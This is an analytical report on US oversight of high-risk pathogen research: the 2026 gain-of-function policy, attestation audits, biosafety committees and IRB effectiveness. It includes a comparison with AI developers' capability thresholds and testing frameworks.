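The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced these rules, does roughly what that lone comment had proposed. It keeps the seven effects almost word for word but drops the list of agents. Any microorganism that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing, or spoil food or materials, now counts as a biological agent. Two other changes broaden the policy's scope further. In 2012, work that disrupted immunity counted only if it had no clinical or agricultural justification, and the new list of outcomes omits that exception. The new policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses.

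The policy divides this research into two classes. Dangerous gain-of-function research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The government will not fund it. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research could lead to one of the same outcomes, with the same kind of consequences. It can receive federal money if a new federal panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), first reviews it and recommends it as falling outside the dangerous class.

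A researcher can move a project from the prohibited class to the permitted one only by changing the experiment so that it is no longer dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the 1976 guidelines, better containment could be enough.

An outcome counts as potential if experts in the field would generally expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". They do not need to be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define any of these phrases numerically. Suppose specialists estimate a 2 per cent chance that an altered flu virus will spread more easily. One committee might call that highly unlikely and require no review, while another might call it non-trivial because even a small chance of a pandemic is serious. At 20 per cent, the question would be whether the risk was substantial,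 and the answer would decide whether the project could receive federal funding.

In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, an analysis for a law firm's clients, Baer (2026) describes this line between the two classes as critical and notes that drawing it will often take scientific judgement. Although the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from a society of environmental journalists, quotes him as saying that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

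Reviewers have to rely heavily on the other half of the definition, consequences for society, to decide which research qualifies. Biologists often adapt a virus to grow in mice or in a new type of cell. This changes the range of hosts it can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes, but most of this work threatens nobody. The policy's examples of significant consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Another example is what it calls an information hazard, so a reviewer has to consider the published method as well as the organism in the laboratory.

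### Harder to evade, easier to overextend

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned for years against risky experiments on viruses, welcomes the change. In Wain-Hobson (2026), *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he argues that no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences may produce. He also makes the good point that a researcher can avoid a list by choosing a close relative of a listed virus, but cannot avoid a rule about transmissibility that way.

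This definition can hold up research that resembles dangerous work in only one respect. In 2025, an executive order with much the same definition led federal agencies to suspend projects that might meet it. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026), 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. Still, studying how the bacterium resists drugs may require growing resistant strains, and conferring resistance is on the list of outcomes. The 2012 policy would not have required review of these tuberculosis projects, because the bacterium was not among its 15 agents.

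The figures come from a republished magazine article and do not show how risky each project was, so some of the suspensions may have been justified. But the figures do show that a definition based on outcomes can cover a whole field that a list left out. The projects are also likely to wait some time for a decision. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that announced the policy to grant holders, research already flagged stays paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Guidance is due by 17 November 2026.

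Outcome definitions also depend on researchers foreseeing their results. The Australian scientists who altered the mousepox virus were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and did not expect the virus to kill vaccinated animals. Defeating a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes, but they could not have declared it in advance. The 2026 policy therefore requires researchers to keep checking as the work proceeds. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

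*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a working paper published by the research organisation RAND on 2 September 2026, proposes a way to make outcome definitions less vague. It recommends that federal agencies adopt an objective and transparent decision framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, which human experts or AI systems could then apply to a proposal. This would help reduce the inconsistency that participants in Gillum and colleagues' workshop feared.

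Such criteria would restore some of the clarity of a list, but also some of its weakness, because a researcher who knows exactly where a threshold lies can design a project just below it. Reviewers would still have to estimate how an altered organism that nobody has made yet will behave. Giving several committees the same proposals, with and without the criteria, would show whether RAND's approach makes decisions more consistent.

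### When the work stays on a computer

The prohibition does not cover purely computational (*in silico*) research. Scientists can develop software and use it to design new forms of biological agents, provided the work involves no country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. If they later propose to make such an agent in a laboratory, the policy applies to that proposal.

The exemption is reasonable in that a computer model cannot infect anyone, and a rule broad enough to cover the few dangerous designs would probably also cover much ordinary modelling. But a scientist could publish a harmful design under the exemption, and someone without a federal grant could try to build it. Two commenters on the 2014 policy had already asked the government to cover computational experiments.

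For now, the White House science office will convene a group of federal agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the government chose this over a ban on funding hazardous biology that uses AI. The same article reports that technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers would screen orders at the point where a design becomes physical material, so the check would not depend on the designer's own opinion of the risk.

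### The researcher's signature

Under the 2026 policy, the principal investigator is the first to decide whether a project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The investigator must do this before applying for federal money and confirm the answer in a signed attestation. If the project qualifies, the institutional review entity (IRE), the university's committee for high-risk work, helps prepare an analysis of risks and benefits. Otherwise, the project may never reach that committee.

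The institution and the funding agency are supposed to check the negative answers. The institution must attest that each proposal has been evaluated and that the investigator has classified it correctly, and a designated official certifies the application. The agency then reviews the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects that the institution missed. But both the official and the agency start from the investigator's description, so they may have trouble noticing risks that it leaves out.

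The investigator is the best informed person in this chain and also has the most to lose by answering yes. Declaring a project potentially dangerous means more paperwork and a federal review that should take up to 90 days, and declaring it dangerous rules out federal funding. An honest scientist may also find it hard to believe that a familiar experiment could cause a disaster. The policy tries to counter these pressures with penalties, including up to five years without federal life-science funding for falsely attesting that a project is in neither category. Baer therefore advises universities to document the scientific reasons for each classification rather than treat it as a routine checkbox.

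A penalty can change behaviour only if violations might be discovered. Under the policy, the ITPRB "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations each year. It could therefore review 2 per cent, or none, and still comply.

### What an audit can catch

Here is an invented example that uses the full 25 per cent. Suppose researchers have wrongly declared 20 projects exempt, and that the university and the funding agency have missed all of them. An audit that picks a quarter of negative attestations at random will, on average, include 5 of the 20. If the auditors recognise 60 per cent of the errors they see, they will catch 3. Each false declaration therefore has a 15 per cent chance of discovery:

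0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

The other 17 projects go ahead without the review they needed. An auditor can miss an error because the file is incomplete, the field is unfamiliar or the definition is open to argument, so a recognition rate of 60 per cent may be an overestimate.

For a researcher who weighs the costs, deterrence requires:

audit rate × recognition rate × penalty > gain from not declaring

Suppose that avoiding the review is worth $300,000 to a laboratory. If a false declaration has a 15 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must cost the laboratory more than $2 million to deter it. A five-year funding ban could easily cost a large laboratory that much, so on these numbers the threat might be enough. If the auditors examine only 5 per cent of attestations, the chance of discovery falls to 3 per cent and the necessary penalty rises to $10 million. Repeated false declarations are riskier.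 A laboratory that makes five, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of discovery, has about a 56 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

The calculation holds only if discovery always leads to the penalty, and a vague definition makes that less likely. Someone who falsely denied having Ebola virus under the 2012 rules had little defense. Someone who misjudged a "non-trivial likelihood" can say that reasonable experts would have agreed with the original answer. If only half of the discovered cases end in the full penalty, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Dropping the list made the definition less clear, which weakens both the first decision and the audit.

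The rule also has little effect on researchers who believe their projects are harmless. They do not expect an auditor to disagree, so they do not consider the penalty. Training, or an early conversation with a biosafety officer, is more likely to influence them.

Auditing 25 per cent would also take a lot of work. If the 20 bad declarations were among 10,000 negative attestations, the auditors would examine 2,500 files to find 3 errors. People who read hundreds of correct files tend to stop looking closely. Auditors who concentrated on laboratories that alter viruses might find more errors for the same effort. Random selection is still useful because it gives everyone some chance of being checked and lets the government estimate how many errors it has missed.

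To make that estimate, the government would need to know the recognition rate. It could measure this by secretly adding files with known errors, as Braithwaite's quality manager did with understrength samples. If the auditors caught 6 of 10 planted errors, officials would have some basis for inferring about 20 false declarations from 3 discoveries. The 2026 policy does not require such a test.

### How AI developers define a threshold

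An AI model's abilities are hard to predict before training and hard to describe in a list, so developers use capability thresholds instead. They set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which abilities call for which safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a dangerous agent using laboratory equipment without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development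 for models at the Critical level.

Anthropic used a similar definition in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes. Google DeepMind defines what it calls critical capability levels. Its staff identify the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then work out the minimum ability it would need to contribute in each way.

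All three companies' thresholds describe a model's effect on people in the world. The companies can't measure that effect directly, because nobody can ask a group of novices to build a weapon and see how many succeed. Staff may instead give the model difficult questions about laboratory work, ask specialists to try to extract dangerous advice from it, or compare how people do on a harmless but similar task with and without it. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a real attacker. The term "measured threshold" therefore overstates what the tests establish, although they do provide evidence of a kind that biologists usually lack when they forecast the properties of a virus that doesn't exist yet.

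Each company runs most of these tests itself and sets the passing mark. Outside specialists help with some of them, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. A finding that a model falls below a threshold resembles a biologist's negative attestation, because the organisation that benefits from the finding also supplies most of the evidence. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so an outside body with enough access could check every one of those models rather than a sample.

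### When the tests happen, and what they can rule out

A biologist has to declare a project before starting it, but an AI company can test a dangerous ability only after training has produced it. Companies often test partly trained versions, but by then a model with the ability may already exist. Employees may be using it at work, and it could be stolen.

Much therefore depends on how often the company tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. It defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of the training method) or six months' worth of improvements made after training. In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training progress.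 It also set alert thresholds below the level of real concern, to allow for what a model might gain before the next test.

The tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. If a model fails easy questions about growing viruses, it probably cannot guide a novice through the whole process. If it answers the hard ones better than most specialists, it may or may not be able to guide a novice, because making a weapon also takes materials, manual skill and patience. The company may then say that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. It can run longer and more expensive studies, or apply the safeguards as if the model had reached the threshold.

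Anthropic's 2025 policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that they were unnecessary. OpenAI can also treat a model as High without firm proof. Both companies took such precautions with models they released in 2025. The burden of proof is much heavier than in the American biology policy, which lets experts set aside an outcome that is possible but highly unlikely.

However, precautions become more burdensome at higher thresholds. At the lower ones, a company can usually add filters and tighter security and still release the product. At the highest, it might have to halt development while competitors catch up. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that its tests rule out the danger, and its own staff decide how much evidence is enough.

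### A threshold the company can move

A developer can also change the thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main dangers. The April 2025 version dropped that category and left persuasion to the company's other rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind, which was working with much the same technology, moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

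Companies can change the timing of reviews in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter schedule had led to rushed testing. This may well have been right, since two careful tests a year can be more useful than four rushed ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

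Virologists have to persuade the government to change its definition of a dangerous experiment, but an AI company can change its own threshold before its next model is ready, unless a law or a binding agreement prevents it. Some freedom to revise is necessary because AI changes so quickly, and the US government has also rewritten its rules for biology several times since 2012.

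## How a committee inside a research institution reviews high-risk biology

At an American university that takes NIH money, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) decides how laboratories contain genetic engineering work, and the institutional review entity (IRE) considers the wider harm a high-risk project could do. Much of this happens in private, but according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must post on a public website the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025.

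NIH also runs its own laboratories, which have their own IBC. On 6 May 2026, that committee considered a registration from the virologist Heinz Feldmann. His group wanted to grow Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus and several of its relatives. Ticks carry the Crimean-Congo virus, which often kills the people it infects.

### From the form to the meeting

A review begins with an application. UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures* requires researchers to submit it with a detailed description of the research and a risk assessment at least two weeks before the meeting. William & Mary's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* rules set the deadline at four weeks. Researchers usually also propose a biosafety level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, the strictest. These levels correspond roughly to the P1 to P4 ratings of 1976.

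The biosafety officer, a safety specialist on the institution's staff, usually reads the form first and may handle simpler cases alone. Before the May meeting, the NIH officer had given preliminary approval to 13 registrations and 37 amendments to existing ones. The minutes (NIH, 2026) show that the committee approved them all unanimously and without comment. Several only replaced older registrations, including one for work on HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis that merged seven earlier registrations with "no significant changes". In practice, the officer's view of which changes are significant largely determines how closely anyone else reviews them.

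Two assigned members reviewed each of the more complicated projects before the whole committee discussed it. UNT Health, the medical campus of the University of North Texas, asks members of its institutional biosafety committee to check whether the forms meet the regulations, whether the researcher and staff know enough, and whether the facilities and containment equipment are suitable. These checks cover whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely, while the question of whether anyone should do it comes up mainly in dual-use review.

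### What the members asked in May

Feldmann's group already had approval to study these viruses at another NIH site and was setting up the work in Frederick, Maryland. The committee members still found a good deal to correct in the group's form. It allowed the group to store viruses in "any fridge or freezer", and the members wanted the rooms named. It also mentioned a permit that was not attached, did not identify the human tissues the cells came from, and included some cloning plasmids by mistake.

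Their most serious objection concerned Hazara virus, a relative not known to cause disease, which laboratories can use in place of dangerous viruses when testing ways to kill them. The members said that it could not stand in for all bunyaviruses, the large group to which it belongs, and that each test must use a virus from the same family as the dangerous virus. If a method killed the stand-in but not the dangerous virus, staff could carry live virus out of a BSL-4 laboratory in a tube they believed was safe.

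This is substantive scrutiny, at least of containment. But the minutes list the project as "unanimously approved as written", while they list some others from the same meeting as approved with minor changes, so an outsider cannot tell whether Feldmann's group had to make the corrections before starting work.

The committee also questioned a plan to compare weakened viruses with deadly ones in mice, because it mixed BSL-2 and BSL-4 work. The researchers explained that once a weakened virus entered the BSL-4 area, staff would treat it as dangerous and never bring it out alive.

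NIH scheduled three hours for the meeting. The agenda included at least 13 projects for individual discussion, which left an average of less than 14 minutes each, even without counting the batch of 50. Specialists who have read the papers can raise specific problems in that time, but it is probably too short to rethink an experiment. The committee unanimously approved each of the three clinical trials and each of the eight virus projects listed for special review.

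For each of those 11 projects, the minutes contain nearly the same sentence, that the members discussed the dual-use potential and had no concerns. For three of the virus projects, the sentence wrongly describes the work as a "clinical protocol", so somebody evidently copied it from the entries for the trials. This does not prove that the members skipped the discussion. For one project, they noted that the researcher had answered "no" to every dual-use question and that this was appropriate. But the minutes rarely explain such conclusions, so a reader has little to check.

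In another case, the committee reviewed a study of gene function in human and mouse cells and had no dual-use concerns "so long as no GOF [gain-of-function] experiments were being performed". That condition depends on the researcher recognising such an experiment if the project moves towards one.

Researchers have to return to the committee when they want to add a virus or start animal work, and five of the eight virus projects in May were amendments of this kind. Between amendments, the committee relies on inspections. The University of South Alabama's *IBC Committee Specifics* provides for one inspection a year in every registered laboratory. An inspector can check the freezers and the training records, but is unlikely to be there when an experiment gives a worrying result.

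### Who sits on an IBC

NIH's guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, who together must be able to judge the safety of the institution's genetic research. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community. Some institutions also need specialists in plants, animals or human gene therapy, and those with high-containment laboratories need a biosafety officer. Virginia Tech (2018) counts seven required roles, depending on the research an institution does.

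Most of the other members usually work for the institution. In the summary of a 2001 meeting, NIH described the typical early IBC as mostly a university's own faculty and officials. Under Virginia Tech's *Policy on Appointment of Members* (2011), the senior vice president for research and innovation appoints the members and may remove them. That official is also responsible for helping the university's research succeed, so someone with a reason to want fewer obstacles can remove a member who raises objections.

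The guidelines also bar members from reviewing projects in which they are involved or have a direct financial interest. Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest for Members of the IBC* (2011) allows such a member only to supply information that the committee requests. At the May meeting, a clinician withdrew from the review of a cancer trial, although the minutes also list her as one of its two assigned reviewers. The committee also approved an amendment from one of its own members, a virologist. Two other members reviewed it, and the minutes record that nobody indicated a conflict, but not whether he abstained. The rule does not cover friendship, rivalry or the prospect that the applicant will soon review the reviewer's own project.

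The NIH committee's list for May included two unaffiliated members. The minutes attribute only one remark to community members, who said they were impressed by how seriously the committee worked and grateful for its oversight. They may have said more, because most comments in the minutes are anonymous. Local residents are unlikely to spot a badly chosen stand-in virus, but they can ask who would warn the neighbours after a leak. They are also the only members the institution does not employ.

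### The institutional review entity

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy requires an IRE to have at least five members who know enough life science to review potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents and IBC members. It also does not require anyone with a background in security or economics, even though the IRE has to consider possible harm to society.

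Institutions have 180 days from the date of the policy, or until 16 January 2027, to set up their IREs. The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need one. One passage limits the duty to institutions that propose or support research with the potential to become dangerous gain-of-function research, but the timetable applies to every institution that receives any federal life-science funding. Under the timetable's wording, a college that studies only plant growth would need a committee of five even though it does none of the research the committee is meant to review.

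Many institutions will probably staff their review committees with people they already have. Under its *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), for example, UNT Health forms its institutional review entity (IRE) from the members of its institutional biosafety committee (IBC), except the community members. The two committees have the same chair and vice-chair and meet one after the other. The biosafety officer is a permanent member of the IRE, coordinates the IBC and serves as the university's contact for dual-use research. UNT Health revised the charter in January under the 2024 policy, which the government has since replaced.

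The public may not attend IRE meetings, and the university does not have to release the minutes. If researchers appeal against a decision that their project falls under the policy, the IRE that made the decision hears the appeal. If that does not settle the matter, it goes to the vice president for research, who appointed the IRE's members.

Sharing members between the two committees makes sense on a campus where few people understand the work, and it reduces the risk that the committees will give a laboratory contradictory instructions. Some details of dangerous experiments also have to stay secret, but local residents could still take part by signing the non-disclosure agreements that the 2026 policy suggests for IRE members. At UNT Health, outsiders must be present when the IBC discusses routine precautions such as gloves and needle handling, but they leave before the same colleagues discuss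 whether an experiment could start a pandemic. The 2026 policy would let the university keep this arrangement.

### Helping to write the plan, then enforcing it

If a federal agency is considering funding a potentially dangerous project, the IRE and the investigator follow their initial analysis by together preparing a full assessment of the project's risks and benefits and a risk mitigation plan. The plan sets out changes to the experiment that should prevent dangerous results, and safeguards such as restricting access to the laboratory or warning journals before publication. These documents go to the federal review body, the ITPRB. Once the project has funding, the IRE checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan and that the plan still suits the risks.

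One objection is that the committee checks its own work, because it helps write the plan it later reviews. If the plan proves too weak, its members have to admit that they helped write it. After months of drafting, they may also come to see the project as partly theirs, which will make it harder to tell a colleague to stop. For much the same reason, American law bars accountants from auditing a public company whose books they also keep.

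Joint drafting can also hide disagreement. Suppose two members of an IRE think an experiment should use a weakened strain, but the investigator insists on the natural virus and the committee gives way. The federal reviewers will receive one assessment and one plan, and the 2026 policy does not require either to mention the disagreement. The policy has no equivalent of Braithwaite's rule that every overruling must be reported to the regulator.

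Still, the committee and the investigator have good reasons to work together early. A virologist can change strains in an afternoon while the project is still a draft, but may lose a year's work by changing them after the experiments have started. The investigator also knows which steps are essential, so a plan the committee wrote alone might fail in the lab or forbid the wrong thing. Researchers may also discuss their doubts more openly with someone helping to design the project than with someone judging it. The survey of researchers who went through Stanford's ethics review offers some support for early discussion, though it relies only on their own accounts.

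The joint work seems easier to defend before funding than afterwards. At the proposal stage, outside reviewers see the plan and can reject its reasoning. During the project, the funding agency has to approve changes, but it relies on the IRE and the investigator to notice when one is needed. An institution could reduce the conflict by giving the yearly check to members who did not help with the plan, and by sending any written dissent to the agency. This would be fairly easy for a large university but difficult for an IRE with only five members, especially if one of them is the biosafety officer whom everybody consults.

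### Committees for hire

Hospitals and clinics that join gene-therapy trials often have no IBC of their own, and NIH allows them to use one run by a commercial firm. The firm supplies the specialists, finds local residents for the unaffiliated seats and organises the meetings, and the institution or the trial's sponsor pays its fees. Advarra and WCG, two of the largest American firms in this business, also run commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) for clinical trials.

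A commercial board normally charges for a review whatever it decides, so it does not lose its fee by refusing a project, but it may lose the customer. A drug company with 20 trials a year can take the next one to another board, and commercial boards advertise how quickly they work. A hospital that wants a more lenient committee can also switch boards, whereas a university vice president would have to replace colleagues one at a time.

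Commercial boards also have some advantages over a university committee. Their members may review dozens of similar gene therapies in a year, while those at a small hospital might see one. They are less likely to work beside the applicant, and a firm that approved a disastrous trial could lose much of its business. But members who have never visited the building will find it harder to check details such as whether its freezers lock. A commercial IBC or IRB is also only partly external, even if its members have no ties to the organisation under review, because that organisation or its sponsor chooses and pays the board.

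NIH's draft template for the minutes of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) would require institutions to post the minutes on their own websites rather than on the site of an "externally administered" IBC (NIH, 2026). Neighbours could then more easily find out what a local clinic is doing, and the clinic would remain publicly responsible for the review.

Most commercial IBC work concerns clinical trials, not experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. But the 2026 policy does not require IRE members to work for the institution, and it does not mention hired committees. If every college with federal life-science money needs an IRE by January, some may look for a company to provide one.

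### What NIH's draft biosafety policy would change

NIH released its draft biosafety policy on 19 August 2026. The current guidelines cover genetic engineering, so a laboratory can grow an unmodified pathogen without the IBC approval that NIH would require for an altered version. The draft would also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, and would drop genetically modified plants. NIH (2026) lists the other main changes in a table:

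| Subject | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for several kinds of lower-risk work |
| Lowering the containment level | NIH must approve every case | IBCs decide for moderate-risk agents; NIH decides first requests for the most dangerous |
| Institution's commitment to NIH | Registers its IBC and updates the membership yearly | Gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve and which lasts four years |
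| Accident reports | Public on request | All posted online, including minor ones |
| Form of minutes and accident reports | Institution chooses | NIH templates compulsory |

Approval by a single member would weaken review of some genetic engineering. It would tighten review of unmodified agents in Risk Group 2, a category that includes salmonella and measles virus, because the present national rule doesn't require institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approval for them. Some institutions already do more than that rule requires. The NIH committee reviewed unmodified viruses in May, and staff at Johns Hopkins told NIH in February that they were reviewing such work.

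The minutes template would address several of the gaps in NIH's own May minutes. Committees would have to record when the meeting started and ended, the main points of discussion, the reasons for decisions and the vote count on each side. They would have to distinguish between approving a project as it stands, approving it on listed conditions and deferring it. NIH also advises them to formally check that researchers meet the conditions, for example by inspecting before work begins. It recommends that a quorum include at least one unaffiliated member. Institutions could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the published version, but not the names of committee members and lead investigators.

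If every accident report were published, staff might be slower to report a small spill, knowing their neighbours would read about it, but NIH could compare reports from different institutions more easily. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026) also describes a proposed centre that would analyse data on biosafety incidents.

NIH may post the formal comments on the draft after it has reviewed them. The feedback it has already published comes from meetings held before the draft appeared, and the draft follows some of it closely. At one meeting, according to NIH (2026), participants supported quicker review for some research but wanted the full IBC to approve work with pathogens in Risk Groups 3 and 4, the most dangerous. The University of Chicago's IBC told NIH that covering unmodified agents was appropriate to the risk. Some microbiologists told NIH that certain experiments with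 toxins belonged under chemical safety.

Other requests are harder to meet through a funding condition. Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, asked NIH for rules based in law that apply to everyone. Safety staff from universities with small research programmes told NIH they often struggle to find enough suitable IBC members. Templates would save them some work, but the wider scope would give their committees more projects to review, and some of these institutions may also need an IRE.

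In early October 2026, NIH was still accepting comments on the policy and had not adopted it. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so IBCs will work under the current guidelines until at least April 2027.

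## Whether institutional committees examine the research or the paperwork

NIH's draft policy would make biosafety committees record their reasons and votes, but a careless review can still produce well-kept minutes. To find out what a committee does with a proposal, someone has to watch a meeting, submit a test case with a known answer, or compare projects before and after review. Researchers have done some of this with institutional review boards (IRBs), much less with institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), and very little with the institutional review entities (IREs) that handle dual-use projects.

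Evidence on IRBs is relevant to dual-use committees because in both, busy people, many of them the applicant's colleagues, read a description of a plan and vote on it. But an IRB considers what might happen to a known group of volunteers during a study, which is easier to predict than what strangers might do with a published method. If IRBs often miss risks to volunteers, dual-use committees are unlikely to do better at predicting misuse.

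### What researchers have counted

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) was the first systematic review of studies of American institutional review boards. It described evaluating the boards as difficult but essential. A larger review from 2015, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review*, sorted 198 papers by what they had studied. Of these, 147 (74 per cent) covered administrative processes and 103 covered the views of board members. Only seven studied research participants, the people the boards exist to protect.

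More recent work has also focused on how boards are composed and run. For *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, Nesom, Petrof and Moore asked 55 IRB directors 77 questions to find out what a typical board looks like. In October 2025, Tumilty, Young and colleagues published a review of research on the membership and expertise of ethics boards. Such studies can show whether a board has a statistician, but not whether the other members considered the statistician's advice.

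Studies of review have measured consistency, compliance and time, but none of them shows how much harm the committees prevent. Researchers can count the days between submission and approval, or check a file against the rules, but an injury that a board prevented leaves no record. Serious harm is also rare. Suppose that one unreviewed project in 10,000 causes a serious accident, and that review halves the rate. A study would need roughly 470,000 projects with review and as many without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No government would allow that experiment, and the worst outcomes of dual-use research are probably even rarer.

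### What boards talk about

For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading American medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The meetings covered 104 proposed studies. For each proposal, they identified which relevant requirements of the Common Rule the application did not adequately address, then checked whether the board raised them.

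| Requirement | Reviews in which the application left a gap | Reviews in which the board did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Reducing risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 55 | 7 (13%) |

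The boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews and asked questions or requested changes about it in 92. Any member can suggest a clearer sentence for a consent form, but comparing risks with benefits takes knowledge of the disease and the treatment, and may mean telling a colleague that the study is not worth doing. Deciding whether the risks are justified is the central task of a substantive review, yet in more than half of the cases where the application left that question open, nobody at the meeting discussed it.

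But the boards did more than edit forms. They discussed how to reduce risks in 79 per cent of the reviews where the application had left a gap. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a critical article on the IRB system, reports that they also often asked investigators to change their research design. The article counts this as a fault of the system, because people usually consider research design outside an IRB's mission. These requests are also the best evidence in the study that reviewers engaged with the work, since it would be hard to ask for a different design without thinking about the proposed one.

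In an interview for Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Charles Lidz called the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious but said they "just sometimes don't cover everything". He thought staff could check consent or privacy under a written procedure, leaving board members more time for safety.

Recordings may miss risks that a member weighed while reading the file and saw no need to mention. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on how to judge the boards, points out that a short discussion may mean only that the proposal was conventional. That explanation is weaker here, because the researchers counted only points that the application had not adequately covered. The sample probably also makes the system look better than it is, since these were leading medical centres and people tend to be more careful when they are being recorded.

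### Different answers to the same proposal

Studies at several hospitals used to need approval from an institutional review board at each one, so researchers could compare how different boards treated the same plan. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review of the evidence, reports that boards sometimes asked for different, even competing, revisions to identical protocols, and that some of their decisions conflicted with federal guidance. The review found the evidence too limited to estimate the burden on researchers or to serve as a basis for reform. It therefore shows that boards disagree, but not how often they would disagree about a serious risk.

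The sociologist Laura Stark watched boards make decisions for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that they rely on their own earlier decisions and tend to treat a new proposal the same way as a similar one they have already discussed. A board can therefore be fairly predictable to the researchers who use it and still differ from a nearby board that started from other cases.

These local precedents save time and help committees treat colleagues at the same institution alike. They can also preserve a poor decision, because an experiment may look routine if the committee once approved another of its type without much thought. NIH's IBC could face this problem with the registrations it approves in batches.

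Disagreement between boards does not by itself show which one was right. A board that demands more changes may have found a real danger or may just be fussy about wording. To tell which, an investigator needs a proposal that a competent reviewer ought to reject.

### A medical device that did not exist

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told a congressional subcommittee how his investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had written a fake research proposal. They invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's own examples of a "significant risk" device. The investigators sent the proposal to three commercial institutional review boards (IRBs), chosen because they required less initial paperwork than others.

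One board asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, so the investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet. The board then unanimously approved the study, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the agency's public database would have turned up no such clearance. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, which afterwards said that it now saw vulnerabilities in the system.

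The other two boards asked questions the investigators could not answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A manager at one board later called the proposal "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had seen while serving on it.

The board that approved the plan had done many of the things an auditor would look for. The full board met, set a condition, checked that the applicant had met it, voted and kept minutes. Anyone who read only that file might have thought the review was careful. The board asked for only one change, to the consent form, which is the part of an application that Lidz and colleagues had heard boards discuss most.

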